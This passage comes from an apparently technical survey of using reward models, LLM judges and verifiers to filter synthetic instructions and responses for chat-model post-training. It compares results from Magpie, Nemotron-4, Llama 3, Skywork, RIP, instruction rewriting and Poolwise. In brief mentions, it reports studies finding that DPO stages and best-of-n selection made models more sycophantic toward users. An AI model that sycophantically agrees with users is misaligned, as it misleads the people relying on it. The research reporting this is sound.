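These results also don't isolate the effect of the reward score. The data from the main filter differs from the unfiltered data in instruction quality, duplicates, reward and length, and any of these differences could have caused the improvement. Every filter in the table includes a reward criterion, so isolating its effect would require training on a dataset of the same size from the same filter with only that criterion removed.

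The closest available comparison is between Filters 2 and 4, which differ only in the reward criterion. The score criterion did better against the stronger opponent (25.15% to 24.20%) and on Arena-Hard (18.9% to 17.9%), while the margin criterion did better against Llama-3-8B-Instruct (52.43% to 50.52%). The results therefore don't favour either criterion. The two datasets may also be largely the same if both criteria remove only a few bad rows.

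The step that keeps the longest responses had a clearer effect. For all five filters that use it, the plain win rate is 1.1 to 5.2 points higher than the length-controlled one. The difference is only 0.3 points for Filter 5, which skips this step, and 0.5 for the unfiltered data. This is probably because training on long responses makes a model write longer ones, which the judge favors. With the main filter, the plain win rate rose by 7.3 points but the length-controlled one by only 3.4, so about half of the apparent improvement seems to be due to length.

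The response generator had a larger effect than the filter. Xu and colleagues replaced the responses in the filtered Air data with ones from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a model they describe as comparable or slightly weaker. The length-controlled win rate fell from 22.66% to 15.01%, a drop more than twice the gain from the main Pro filter. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also found that the generator's size had the largest effect on the trained model's quality, and that filtering had a smaller one.

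Xu and colleagues also built preference pairs. They sampled five responses to each of 100,000 instructions, scored them with ArmoRM, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Adding a DPO stage with these pairs raised Magpie-Pro's length-controlled win rate from 25.08% to 50.10% and its Arena-Hard score from 18.9% to 35.7%. These gains are far larger than any filter achieved, but the DPO stage also added data and used a different training method. Without a comparison against pairs in random order, it's unclear how much of the gain came from ArmoRM's ranking.

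The experiments also don't show whether filtering makes the trained model more accurate, because the paper's tests of maths and factual knowledge cover only models trained on filtered data.

### Nemotron-4 340B

NVIDIA used its own reward model at several stages of making the training data for Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, a chat model. Over 98% of the data for supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation was synthetic, and people supplied about 20,000 examples, half of them from HelpSteer2.

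For supervised fine-tuning, a language model wrote three-turn dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored each dialogue, and NVIDIA dropped those below a fixed threshold. The technical report doesn't give the threshold or compare models trained with and without this filter. For coding data, an LLM judge instead assessed whether each solution was correct. That was probably wise, because the reward model's training data contained no prompts with code.

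To build preference pairs, NVIDIA had several intermediate versions of the model answer each prompt. When a prompt had a known answer, or a constraint that a program could check, NVIDIA used a correct response as the chosen one and an incorrect response as the rejected one. For most prompts, which had neither, it first used an LLM judge to compare each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and kept the pair only if both verdicts agreed.

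NVIDIA later switched to the reward model, which had picked the better response in 87% of RewardBench's hard chat questions, against 54% for the LLM judge. The switch made sense, since 54% is barely better than guessing. But the comparison is a little unfair to LLM judges. NVIDIA had tuned the reward model's combining weights on the same benchmark, and its report lists much higher accuracy for other LLM judges, including 70% for GPT-4o and 81% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

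NVIDIA also used the reward model's scores to filter the pairs. It trained with both the DPO loss and a supervised loss on the chosen responses, so a poor chosen response would have taught the model to write poor text. Where no known answer was available, NVIDIA therefore kept only pairs whose chosen response scored well. This left 160,000 pairs.

NVIDIA then found a use for the size of the score gap. DPO uses only the order of the two responses and pushes them as far apart as it can, even when the rejected one is nearly as good. According to NVIDIA, this causes overfitting and makes the model unlearn good responses. Its alternative, Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), trains the model towards a gap that matches the reward model's:

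$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_c \mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_r \mid x)}\;\approx\;\eta\,\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the frozen copy, and β and η are constants, with η set to 1. DPO training pushes the gap on the left side to grow without limit. If the two responses' scores differ by 0.2, RPO's target preference probability is 0.55, and if they differ by 3, it is 0.95. DPO's target is 1 in both cases.

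For this stage, NVIDIA filtered the chosen responses less strictly and used 300,000 pairs. After three rounds, the model's score on IFEval, a benchmark of constraints that a program can check, rose from 61.7% to 79.9%. NVIDIA changed the method, the number of pairs and the strictness of the filter at the same time, so the improvement may have come from any of them.

### Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report, describes best-of-n selection on a large scale. For each prompt, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 responses from its best current chat model and trained on the one that its reward model scored highest. It repeated this over six rounds, using newer models each time. For prompts in languages other than English, Meta ran simple checks on the responses before scoring them with the reward model. For example, it checked that a response to a Hindi prompt written in Latin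 letters wasn't in Devanagari script.

Best-of-n selection can still leave bad responses in the data, so Meta also filtered it using two measures of quality. One was the reward score, which counted as high if it was in the top quarter. The other was a rating by Llama 3, on a three-point scale for general English and a two-point scale for code. On both scales, only the maximum rating counted as high. Meta kept an example if either measure was high.

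The report notes "high disagreement rates" between the two measures but gives no figure. Some disagreement is inevitable, because the reward criterion always accepts a quarter of the examples and the rating has no fixed quota. Suppose 250 out of 1,000 examples pass on reward and 400 get full marks from Llama. Even if the 400 include all 250, the measures disagree about 150 examples. If the two groups don't overlap, the measures disagree about 650. A high rate of disagreement therefore doesn't by itself show that the two measures rank responses very differently.

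Meta combined the measures because this gave the best recall (the share of good examples that a filter keeps) on an internal test set. But this result follows from the rule, because a filter that accepts whatever either measure accepts can't have lower recall than either one alone. The report doesn't give the share of kept examples that were good, which would be more useful. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a reward filter and a hallucination filter rejected largely different samples, which is some independent evidence that combining different checks can help.

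Meta also found that a filter can be too strict. Earlier versions of Llama 3 judged coding responses on correctness and style, and Meta at first kept only those that passed both. Models trained on this data did worse on benchmarks, mainly because the filter had removed too many difficult prompts. Meta fixed the problem by revising responses to the hardest prompts until they passed. The filter was an LLM judge, but a high threshold on a reward score could have the same effect, since responses to hard prompts tend to be worse. NVIDIA similarly found that one model's responses had lower average helpfulness scores on real user prompts than on synthetic ones, and took this as a sign that the real prompts were harder.

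Meta used checks with a definite outcome when they were available. It ran about a million synthetic coding dialogues through syntax checks and unit tests, and kept only those that passed. In maths, it kept solutions with the correct final answer, and filtered out solutions with faulty steps using reward models trained to assess reasoning.

### Skywork-Reward

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) selected preference pairs to train a new reward model rather than a chatbot. They started with about 378,000 pairs, roughly 93% of them from four Magpie datasets, and kept about 80,000.

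Each Magpie pair consisted of the best and worst of five responses, according to their ArmoRM scores. Liu and colleagues ranked the pairs by the mean of their two scores and kept the top 30% of the maths pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs and the top 10% of the rest.

The mean doesn't measure the gap between the two responses' scores, so a pair with scores of 0.17 and 0.16 ranks above one with 0.19 and 0.09, although the second shows a much clearer difference. Liu and colleagues report that the selected pairs had a diverse range of gaps, but don't claim that the rule is optimal.

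Responses from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 often scored higher than those from the 70-billion-parameter models. Liu and colleagues attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM and corrected it by hand, subtracting 0.1 from the scores of the 8-billion-parameter model's data and 0.05 from those of the older 70-billion-parameter model's. These corrections are large because ArmoRM's scores are so close together. After selection, only 42 of the 98,000 pairs from the smallest model remained, compared with 29,682 of the 98,000 from the newer 70-billion-parameter model. The developers' view of which models were better therefore strongly influenced which pairs were selected.

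They may have been right about ArmoRM, but each model also wrote its own instructions, so the smallest one may instead have scored well because it wrote easier requests. Its data may not have been worse either. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, equal amounts of unfiltered data from the two sizes of model gave almost the same length-controlled win rate. However, that test used supervised fine-tuning, and preference pairs for a reward model may behave differently.

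Training on the selected pairs instead of all 378,000 raised accuracy on RewardBench from 91.8% to 92.5% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and from 92.6% to 93.8% for one with 27 billion. But the selection also reduced Magpie's share of the data from 93% to 73% and removed many safety pairs, and some of the Magpie prompts overlapped with the benchmark's. Liu and colleagues didn't try a random selection with the same mix of sources, so ArmoRM's contribution is unknown. The new reward models also learned largely from ArmoRM's judgements, because this older model labelled the Magpie pairs.

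### Practice in 2025 and 2026

More recent reports show developers moving from scalar reward models to LLM judges and verifiers for much of this work. Apertus, an open language model from Switzerland, is an example. *Apertus* (2025) reports that, for the first version, the developers scored responses with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a successor to the Skywork models, and then trained on the scores and rankings. They used this reward model only for uncontroversial topics, where they considered correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness adequate criteria.

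According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers of the next version still paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, but used an LLM judge to score the responses. The judge rated each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The developers averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, instead of using the single rating it would write. If the judge gives a 10% probability to a 3, 60% to a 4 and 30% to a 5, the score is 4.2. This makes ties less likely, which helps in finding the best and worst responses. The responses came from 24 models with 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters, so that their quality would vary widely.

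The same developers also used online DPO, which needs no fixed set of responses. The model in training writes several responses to a prompt, a judge scores them, and the model immediately learns from the best and worst. This judge was smaller and rated only helpfulness, because the four ratings were highly correlated. Online DPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score from 80.2 to 86.1, while DPO on the fixed dataset, starting from the same model, left the score nearly unchanged at 80.0. The two runs used different judges, but *Apertus 1.5* attributes the gain to training on the model's own responses.

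Olmo 3's developers built preference pairs from a strong and a weak model, a method that needs no scores. One reason they used such pairs for the reasoning version, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), is that their earlier method, which used an LLM judge, needed responses from a wide range of models, and few models had openly available reasoning. They filtered the chosen responses by topic but did not filter the rejected ones, on the theory that errors there might provide useful contrast.

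The non-reasoning version of Olmo 3 combines both approaches. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 125,000 unscored pairs from a strong and a weak model, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. In the paper's experiments, the DPO stage more than doubled how often the 7-billion-parameter model sycophantically agreed with the user, and the unscored pairs led to more of this than the judged pairs did.

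NVIDIA has changed its approach too. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning on more than 18 million samples. The filters include checks for malformed examples and repetitive reasoning, keyword searches for nationalistic content, verifiers and LLM judges. The description of the filtering doesn't mention a scalar reward model, although NVIDIA had relied on one 18 months earlier. For reinforcement learning, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a generative reward model, a language model that NVIDIA trained to write out its assessment. It compares every pair of responses to a prompt, so eight responses would require 28 comparisons, but only eight scores from a scalar model.

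Scalar reward models are still used, however. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses a Skywork model to score responses during reinforcement learning, with a length penalty. Bhattacharjee and colleagues write that synthetic data pipelines commonly filter with reward models or LLM judges. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) says best-of-n selection with a reward model is common in modern training, and recommends auditing it because it can make some models more sycophantic.

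## Can a reward model judge the instruction as well as the response?

A reward model can judge an instruction only indirectly. It takes both the instruction and the response as input, but its training labels describe only the response, not whether the instruction was clear or worth training on. To remove bad instructions, a developer can use a language model to rate them, as Magpie did, or infer their quality from the scores of their responses. The second approach works if bad instructions lead to low scores and good ones don't.

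The quality of an instruction can mean either how clear and answerable it is or how much training on it improves a model. Most of the experiments measure the second.

### Rejecting Instruction Preferences

In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) developed a filter called Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP). They assume that unclear or contradictory instructions tend to produce poor responses, and that these responses vary more because some are based on a misinterpretation of what the user wants.

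The model to be trained writes 64 responses to each instruction. ArmoRM scores them, and the best and worst become the chosen and rejected responses in a preference pair. RIP keeps the instruction if the rejected response is long and scores well and the gap between the two scores is small. Otherwise it discards the instruction and all its responses. RIP uses length because earlier studies had linked longer responses, even rejected ones, to better results after training.

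Yu and colleagues tested RIP on 20,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT that includes nonsense and fragments without a question. Of the several cut-offs they tried, the medians worked best. With these, an instruction passed if its rejected response scored at least 0.126 and had a length of at least 1,878 (probably characters), and the gap was below 0.042. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on the remaining pairs. The table also includes WildBench, in which an LLM judge uses checklists to score responses to 1,024 difficult user requests.

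| Training data | Instructions | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 20.9 | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| Unfiltered | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Instructions that an LLM judge called useful | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| RIP, score and length only | 6,762 | 57.1 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| RIP, all three criteria | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

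In their abstract, Yu and colleagues report gains over unfiltered data of 9.4% on AlpacaEval 2, 8.7% on Arena-Hard and 9.9% on WildBench. The first figure is a difference in percentage points and the third is a relative increase. The Arena-Hard figure matches neither measure, since the detailed results show a gain of 5.2 points, or a relative gain of 14%. The improvement is substantial by either measure, and longer answers don't explain it, because the model's AlpacaEval responses became slightly shorter.

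RIP also raised the Arena-Hard score of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, from 70.5% without the filter to 82.9% with it. With the same cut-offs, 44% of the instructions passed, compared with 23% for the smaller model. This may be partly because the larger model wrote only 32 responses per instruction, which makes a very bad one less likely. A stronger model also handles difficult requests better, so whether an instruction passes depends on the model as well as on the instruction.

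### Which criteria matter

Adding the gap to the other two criteria raised the length-controlled win rate by only 0.7 points, partly because an instruction whose worst response scores well has less room for a large gap.

Yu and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo rate the instructions without seeing any responses. It rated 31.6% of the unfiltered ones low-quality. Filtering by the rejected response's score reduced this to 7.9%, and filtering by its length to 14.5%, but filtering by the gap only to 26.5%. Applying all three filters left no low-quality instructions. A low score for the rejected response therefore tends to identify instructions that another model rates as poor, while a large gap is only a weak sign of them.

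The length criterion can matter more than the score. On HelpSteer2, where people had rated two responses per instruction, the best version of RIP filtered by length alone, keeping the half of the instructions with the longest rejected responses. This raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.2% to 34.6%.

Removing instructions with RIP helped more than only fixing bad pairs by choosing a less extreme rejected response, at least according to ArmoRM, which had also done the filtering. Yu and colleagues tried this fix without removing any instructions. The trained model's responses to a validation set had an average ArmoRM score of 0.184, compared with 0.183 for ordinary pairs and 0.190 for RIP.

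### Synthetic instructions and answer consistency

Yu and colleagues used the 4,538 surviving instructions as examples for generating new ones, eight at a time, and filtered the results with RIP again. This method, Self-RIP, reached a length-controlled win rate of 60.2%. Generating from unfiltered examples, without filtering the results, reached 49.1%.

In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, a later method by several of the same researchers, the model reasons about two example instructions before it writes a new one. The researchers found that a single RIP threshold for the whole dataset changed the mix of topics, because scores are higher in some categories than in others. They therefore generated 32 instructions from each pair of examples and kept the one whose worst response scored highest. This rule compares only instructions generated from the same pair, and it doesn't use length or the gap.

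The filter raised the result for synthetic instructions from 53.9% to 54.7%, averaged over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard with two judges each. The same kind of filter helped more on human-written WildChat instructions, raising the result from 46.8% to 50.7%, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise in the human data. Reasoning before writing the synthetic instructions mattered much more than filtering them, since without that reasoning the result before filtering was only 47.4%.

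For maths and science questions, the researchers could check answers instead of relying on a reward model alone. Their method, answer consistency, has three steps:

1. The model reasons step by step to write a question together with a target answer.
2. It solves the question several times from scratch, without seeing the target.
3. The filter keeps the question only if the most common answer matches the target.

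The target has an advantage over the later attempts because the model worked it out while constructing the problem. An older method, self-consistency, requires at least half of the attempts to agree with each other and uses no separate target.

The researchers used the questions to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. The table shows the trained model's average accuracy on three maths benchmarks and one science benchmark. For the last column, they cut every dataset to 893 questions.

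| Filter | Questions kept | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with 893 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 53.0 | 50.9 |
| Self-consistency | 4,034 | 55.1 | 52.7 or 53.1 |
| RIP | 2,419 | 56.2 | 52.7 or 53.1 |
| Answer consistency | 2,926 | 57.2 | 54.2 |

Two of the paper's tables swap the last-column figures for self-consistency and RIP, so the order of those two is unclear. Answer consistency was best in both comparisons, and training on 10,000 questions filtered this way raised accuracy to 58.7%. RIP did surprisingly well for a method that never checks an answer. Quality here means how much the data helps a model answer correctly after training, which is firmer evidence than an LLM judge's preferences.

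When a question fails the answer consistency test, either the target is wrong or the question is too hard for the model, and the filter doesn't show which. A comparison in the appendix suggests that wrong targets are common. When the model wrote its questions and targets without reasoning, only 646 of 5,000 passed. The questions were probably no harder, so most of the additional failures must have come from wrong targets.

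### Rewriting instructions instead of discarding them

*Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) uses low response scores to decide which instructions to repair. The model in training writes two responses to an instruction, and ArmoRM scores both. If the lower score is below 0.13, GPT-4o rates the instruction on seven criteria, including clarity, completeness and answerability, and rewrites it. The model in training then writes two new responses, and the process repeats up to three times.

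One of their examples is "How long is the needle inside the monkey's ear?", for which the model invented the answers 2 cm and 2.5 cm. GPT-4o rewrote the question to ask for the typical length of needles used in veterinary procedures on monkeys' ears. The new question is answerable, but it isn't obviously what the user wanted to know. Training on the original question could also have taught a model to say that it lacked the necessary information.

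Lee and colleagues applied the method to 32,000 instructions from UltraFeedback. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a length-controlled win rate of 18.8% after DPO training on the rewritten data, compared with 11.9% after training on the original data. Filtering the original data with RIP lowered the win rate to 8.6%. Yu and colleagues may have had better results with RIP because their WildChat data was noisier, so there was more to gain from removing instructions.

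It's unclear how much ArmoRM's selection contributed. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o rewrote every instruction once, regardless of its score, and the win rate was 19.5%. When GPT-4o rewrote them without the seven criteria, the win rate was still 16.2%. Most of the benefit seems to come from a strong model rewriting the instructions, and the threshold mainly saves money.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the gains depended on ArmoRM. They still used it to select instructions, but labeled the preference pairs with an older reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Rewriting then raised the length-controlled win rate from 11.7% to 13.9%. When the OpenAssistant model was used for both steps, rewriting raised the rate from 16.6% to 17.2% with DPO, and from 8.1% to 13.8% with SimPO, a related method that needs no frozen copy of the model. Some results on other benchmarks fell slightly.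 Rewriting can help with other reward models, but the 6.9-point gain with ArmoRM and DPO isn't typical.

Finally, they compared ArmoRM with people on 30 instructions, half of which ArmoRM had selected for rewriting. Three annotators judged each one. ArmoRM agreed with the majority on which instructions needed rewriting in 76.7% of cases, and on which response was better in 71.4%. With so few instructions, the first figure is compatible with a true rate from about 59% to 88%.

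The first figure is also weak evidence on whether low scores reveal bad instructions. The guidelines required annotators to conclude that an instruction had issues if either response received a low score. The annotators therefore had to make the same inference as the method, so their agreement with ArmoRM mainly shows that both gave low scores to similar responses.

### Bad instructions and hard ones

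A hard instruction can produce the same pattern of scores as a bad one. Take the question "In how many ways can eight rooks stand on a chessboard so that no two attack each other and none is on the diagonal from a1 to h8?" It is clear and complete, and the answer is 14,833. A small model will sometimes get it right and sometimes leave out the diagonal condition and answer 40,320. The table compares invented scores for this question with invented scores for a vague request.

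| | Lowest score | Length of that response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIP's cut-off | at least 0.126 | at least 1,878 | below 0.042 |
| The rook problem | 0.104 | 620 | 0.058 |
| "Tell me something about history" | 0.131 | 2,050 | 0.021 |

RIP discards the rook problem on all three criteria and keeps the vague request, which almost any fluent page of text would satisfy. Lee and colleagues' method would send the rook problem to GPT-4o, which would have little to clarify and might change the problem. Answer consistency does better if the target is right. It keeps the question if four of ten attempts give 14,833, three give 40,320 and the other three all give different answers. Self-consistency discards the question in that case because fewer than half the attempts agree. But if most attempts leave out the diagonal condition, answer consistency also discards the question.

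Among the instructions that RIP removed, Yu and colleagues found 646 that asked for a very short reply to a message, so the responses were short because the model followed the instruction. RIP also removed technical requests, such as one to improve a piece of emergency shutdown code, although it kept a more specific question about an "access denied" error. The researchers acknowledge that instructions with large gaps "are not necessarily low-quality".

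Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, treat low scores as a sign of difficulty from the start. They used a Skywork reward model to score ten responses to each UltraFeedback instruction, then divided the instructions into quarters by average score. GPT-4o's difficulty ratings matched this division in more than 85% of cases. ArmoRM, another reward model, ranked the instructions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Two reward models can therefore rank instructions similarly without either measuring how well the instructions are written.

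Removing hard instructions can still improve training. When Xiao and colleagues trained Tülu 3, a Llama-based model, with DPO, the hardest quarter of the instructions gave a length-controlled win rate of 24.2%, compared with an average of 29.5% for equally large samples of easier ones. Training on only the easiest 30% gave 38.9%, compared with 34.4% for the full dataset. Taking the chosen responses for hard instructions from a stronger model didn't help, which suggests that poor responses weren't the main problem. But the value of hard instructions can depend on the model's ability. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a more capable model, the hardest quarter was almost as useful as the rest (34.3% against 34.8%).

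These results also mean that RIP's gains don't confirm its assumption. A filter that removed hard instructions could produce similar gains in a weaker model, even if none of the instructions were badly written.

Lee and colleagues provide a more direct test. They had an LLM judge rate 1,500 instructions on the seven criteria, then scored 16 responses to each. The best response averaged 0.150 for high-quality instructions and 0.128 for low-quality ones, and the worst averaged 0.092 and 0.063. Better instructions therefore get better responses on average. But the gap between best and worst was nearly the same, at 0.058 and 0.065, so the evidence for greater variation is weak.

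The link is also much weaker for individual instructions. When GPT-4o rewrote them, improvement on each of the seven criteria correlated at less than 0.1 with improvement in response scores. For the completeness criterion, the correlation was about zero. A developer can expect a group of low-scoring instructions to contain more bad ones, but can't conclude much from a single low score.

### Is variation bad?

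RIP treats a large gap as a warning, but there is a case for the opposite view. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, argue that DPO learns little from an instruction whose responses are all about equally good. They convert the score difference between each pair of responses into a preference probability *p*, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and define

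$$\text{PVar}(x) = \text{average of } \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 \text{ over all pairs of responses to } x$$

A pair with a probability of 0.55 contributes 0.0025 to the variance, and one with 0.95 contributes about 0.20. Guo and colleagues proved that when the probabilities come from the model's own preferences, the size of the DPO update from an instruction is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance. An instruction with near-zero variance therefore produces almost no update. High variance doesn't guarantee that an instruction is useful, because a large update can also teach the model something useless.

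Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 36.2% after training on the half of the UltraFeedback instructions with the highest variance, compared with 34.8% for the other half and 34.9% for a random half. The difference was larger for real user conversations, at 36.2% against 32.9%, so noise in the instructions doesn't explain the disagreement with RIP.

The two measures may capture different things. If one response out of 64 is terrible and the others are equally good, the gap is large, but only 63 of the 2,016 possible pairs show a clear preference, so the variance is low. RIP would discard this instruction for its gap, and Guo and colleagues' rule would also rank it low. The rules conflict when many responses are good and many are bad. We would expect that mix from an ambiguous instruction, but also from a hard question that the model is just learning to answer.

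### Difficulty and diversity after filtering

Filtering WildChat with RIP removed many coding questions, but the trained model still improved at technical tasks. Its WildBench score rose from 32.2 to 36.6 for maths and data analysis, and from 37.1 to 41.4 for coding.

The results are less reassuring for synthetic instructions that came from good examples. The final filter in Self-RIP raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.6% to 60.2%. However, Arena-Hard fell from 43.7% to 42.1%, and the WildBench score for coding fell from 44.6 to 38.2. In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, the filter also raised AlpacaEval 2 results and lowered Arena-Hard by one or two points. The Arena-Hard changes are small enough to be noise, but the pattern is what one would expect if the filter had started removing useful hard instructions.

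Rewriting keeps more of the original material. In a check of 60 rewritten instructions, Lee and colleagues' annotators found that 88.4% still had the same core task. One exception was a question about chopping vegetables with a corkscrew, which became advice on using a knife safely. The instructions also didn't become easier as measured by instruction-following difficulty, which compares how well a model predicts a response with and without the instruction. The average rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.68.

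None of these papers measures instruction diversity before and after in a way that would show what was lost. Yu and colleagues plotted the instructions on a map and saw whole clusters disappear, only some of which were junk. Lee and colleagues found that SimPO did worse when they raised the threshold and rewrote more instructions. They suspect the responses had become too similar but didn't test this.

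## Can scores be compared between different prompts?

Several of the filters described so far compare scores across prompts. Magpie's main filter keeps every response that scores above −12, whatever the prompt, and RIP discards any prompt whose lowest-scoring response is below 0.126. These cut-offs make sense only if a score means roughly the same thing for a limerick as for a proof, which training on preference pairs doesn't guarantee. Even so, raw scores are fairly useful for comparing responses to different prompts, and the most obvious correction makes selection worse.

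### What preference pairs leave open

Take a reward model *r* and add a constant *c(x)* to all of its scores for prompt *x*, with a different constant for each prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

The constant cancels in the difference between two scores for the same prompt, as it does in Magpie's margin. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on such differences, so both versions of the model have the same loss. They also have the same accuracy on RewardBench and similar benchmarks, which only compare responses to the same prompt. Same-prompt pairs therefore cannot show which constants are right, however many are collected.

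Suppose the two responses to prompt A score 3 and 2, and the two responses to prompt B score 1 and 0. The difference within each pair is 1, which gives a preference probability of 0.73. A filter that keeps the top half of the pool keeps both responses to A. Adding 2.5 to both of B's scores makes them 3.5 and 2.5. Both preference probabilities are still 0.73, but the filter now keeps one response to each prompt. A fixed threshold of 1.5 would keep two responses before the shift and all four after it.

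The constants affect every rule that compares scores across prompts, including RIP's cut-off for the worst response, but not rules that compare responses to the same prompt, such as best-of-n selection. They also affect comparisons of two language models by average score, unless both models answered the same prompts.

In practice the constants aren't arbitrary, because one network scores every prompt. If it learns from same-prompt pairs that complete answers are preferred to incomplete ones, it will probably score complete answers higher on every prompt. Sun and colleagues argued that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. When responses to different prompts are pooled for selection, that order has to hold across prompts, and experiments have to test whether it does.

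### Why ratings are different

Rating regression does penalise a shift. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, show this by splitting the squared error for one prompt into two parts. If *n* responses have scores *r_j* and ratings *h_j*, the errors are *e_j = r_j − h_j*, and

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j-\bar e)^2 \;+\; (\bar r-\bar h)^2$$

where a bar marks the average over the prompt's responses. The first term measures errors in the differences between responses, and adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged. The second term compares the prompt's average score with its average rating. If annotators gave the responses to B ratings of 1 and 0, the original scores have a loss of zero, and the shift of 2.5 raises it to 6.25.

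Training on ratings therefore pulls each prompt's average score towards its average rating, so the scores are only as comparable between prompts as the ratings are. If annotators rate limericks generously and proofs harshly, the network will learn to score limericks too high relative to proofs.

### The Poolwise test

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed Poolwise to test pooled selection directly. It takes a pool of responses to many prompts, keeps the 30% with the highest scores, and averages an independent quality label over that 30%. It reports within-prompt accuracy separately.

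The main pool comes from HelpSteer's validation set and has 378 prompts with four responses each. The filter keeps 454 of these 1,512 responses. "Quality" here means the helpfulness rating, from 0 to 4. A random selection has an average rating of 2.83, and selecting by the ratings themselves gives 3.73.

Sets selected with six open reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had averages from 3.20 to 3.33. Three of the models were trained on preference pairs and three on ratings. ArmoRM, using only its helpfulness score, did best, followed by another model trained on ratings. Both were trained partly on HelpSteer ratings, which may have helped.

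### Training with the right prompt averages

Based on the split of the loss, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models in three ways on 5,239 prompts from HelpSteer, each with four rated responses. The first version used the full loss. The second used the same loss but with the average ratings shuffled between prompts, so that the differences within each prompt were right but the averages were wrong. The third had no term for the average. They kept everything else the same and trained each version five times with different random seeds. The table shows the results on 1,123 new prompts, where selecting responses at random gives an average rating of 2.850 and the best possible selection gives 3.808.

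| Prompt averages in training | Within-prompt accuracy, 0.6B parameters (%) | Rating of selected responses, 0.6B | Within-prompt accuracy, 1.7B parameters (%) | Rating of selected responses, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 73.4 | 3.297 | 75.3 | 3.345 |
| Shuffled | 73.7 | 3.175 | 74.7 | 3.234 |
| None | 74.2 | 3.202 | 76.1 | 3.226 |

At both sizes, the model trained without averages was best at ranking responses to the same prompt, but it selected worse data than the model trained with the correct averages. For the larger model, the gap was 0.118 points, with an interval from 0.072 to 0.160. That is small on a scale from 0 to 4, but large relative to what selection can achieve: the larger model achieved 52% of the possible improvement over random selection with the correct averages, and 39% without them. Including the extra term with shuffled averages didn't help, which shows that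 the benefit comes from matching the right average to each prompt.

A second experiment used preference pairs from HelpSteer2 together with their ratings, and included ordinary Bradley-Terry training. The researchers tested these models on the 378-prompt pool. The 1.7-billion-parameter model trained by regression with correct averages selected responses with an average rating of 3.22, compared with 3.04 for the Bradley-Terry model of the same size. When the task was instead to pick the best of four responses to each prompt, the two differed by only 0.016 points, within the margin of error. Best-of-n results alone would therefore not have revealed the difference between the two methods.

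The prompt averages don't account for all of the 0.18-point gap, because regression without them still reached 3.16. The rest must come from other differences between the methods, such as regression's use of rating gaps, which plain Bradley-Terry training discards.

### Subtracting the average score makes selection worse

If the constants were arbitrary, removing them should improve pooled selection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this with the six open reward models. For each prompt, they had two small language models write 12 reference responses and subtracted their average score from the score of every response to that prompt in the pool. This subtraction can't change the order of responses to the same prompt.

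| Reward model | Trained on | Rating of selected responses, raw scores | Change after subtraction | Share of selection replaced | Rating of responses removed | Rating of responses added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 |
| Tülu 3 8B RM | Pairs | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 |
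| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 |
| URM | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 |
| DPA | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 |

All six models selected worse responses after the subtraction. The change in average rating equals the share of responses replaced times the difference in average rating between those added and those removed. For the first model, that is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33, which leaves the average rating of its selected responses only 0.11 above that of random selection.

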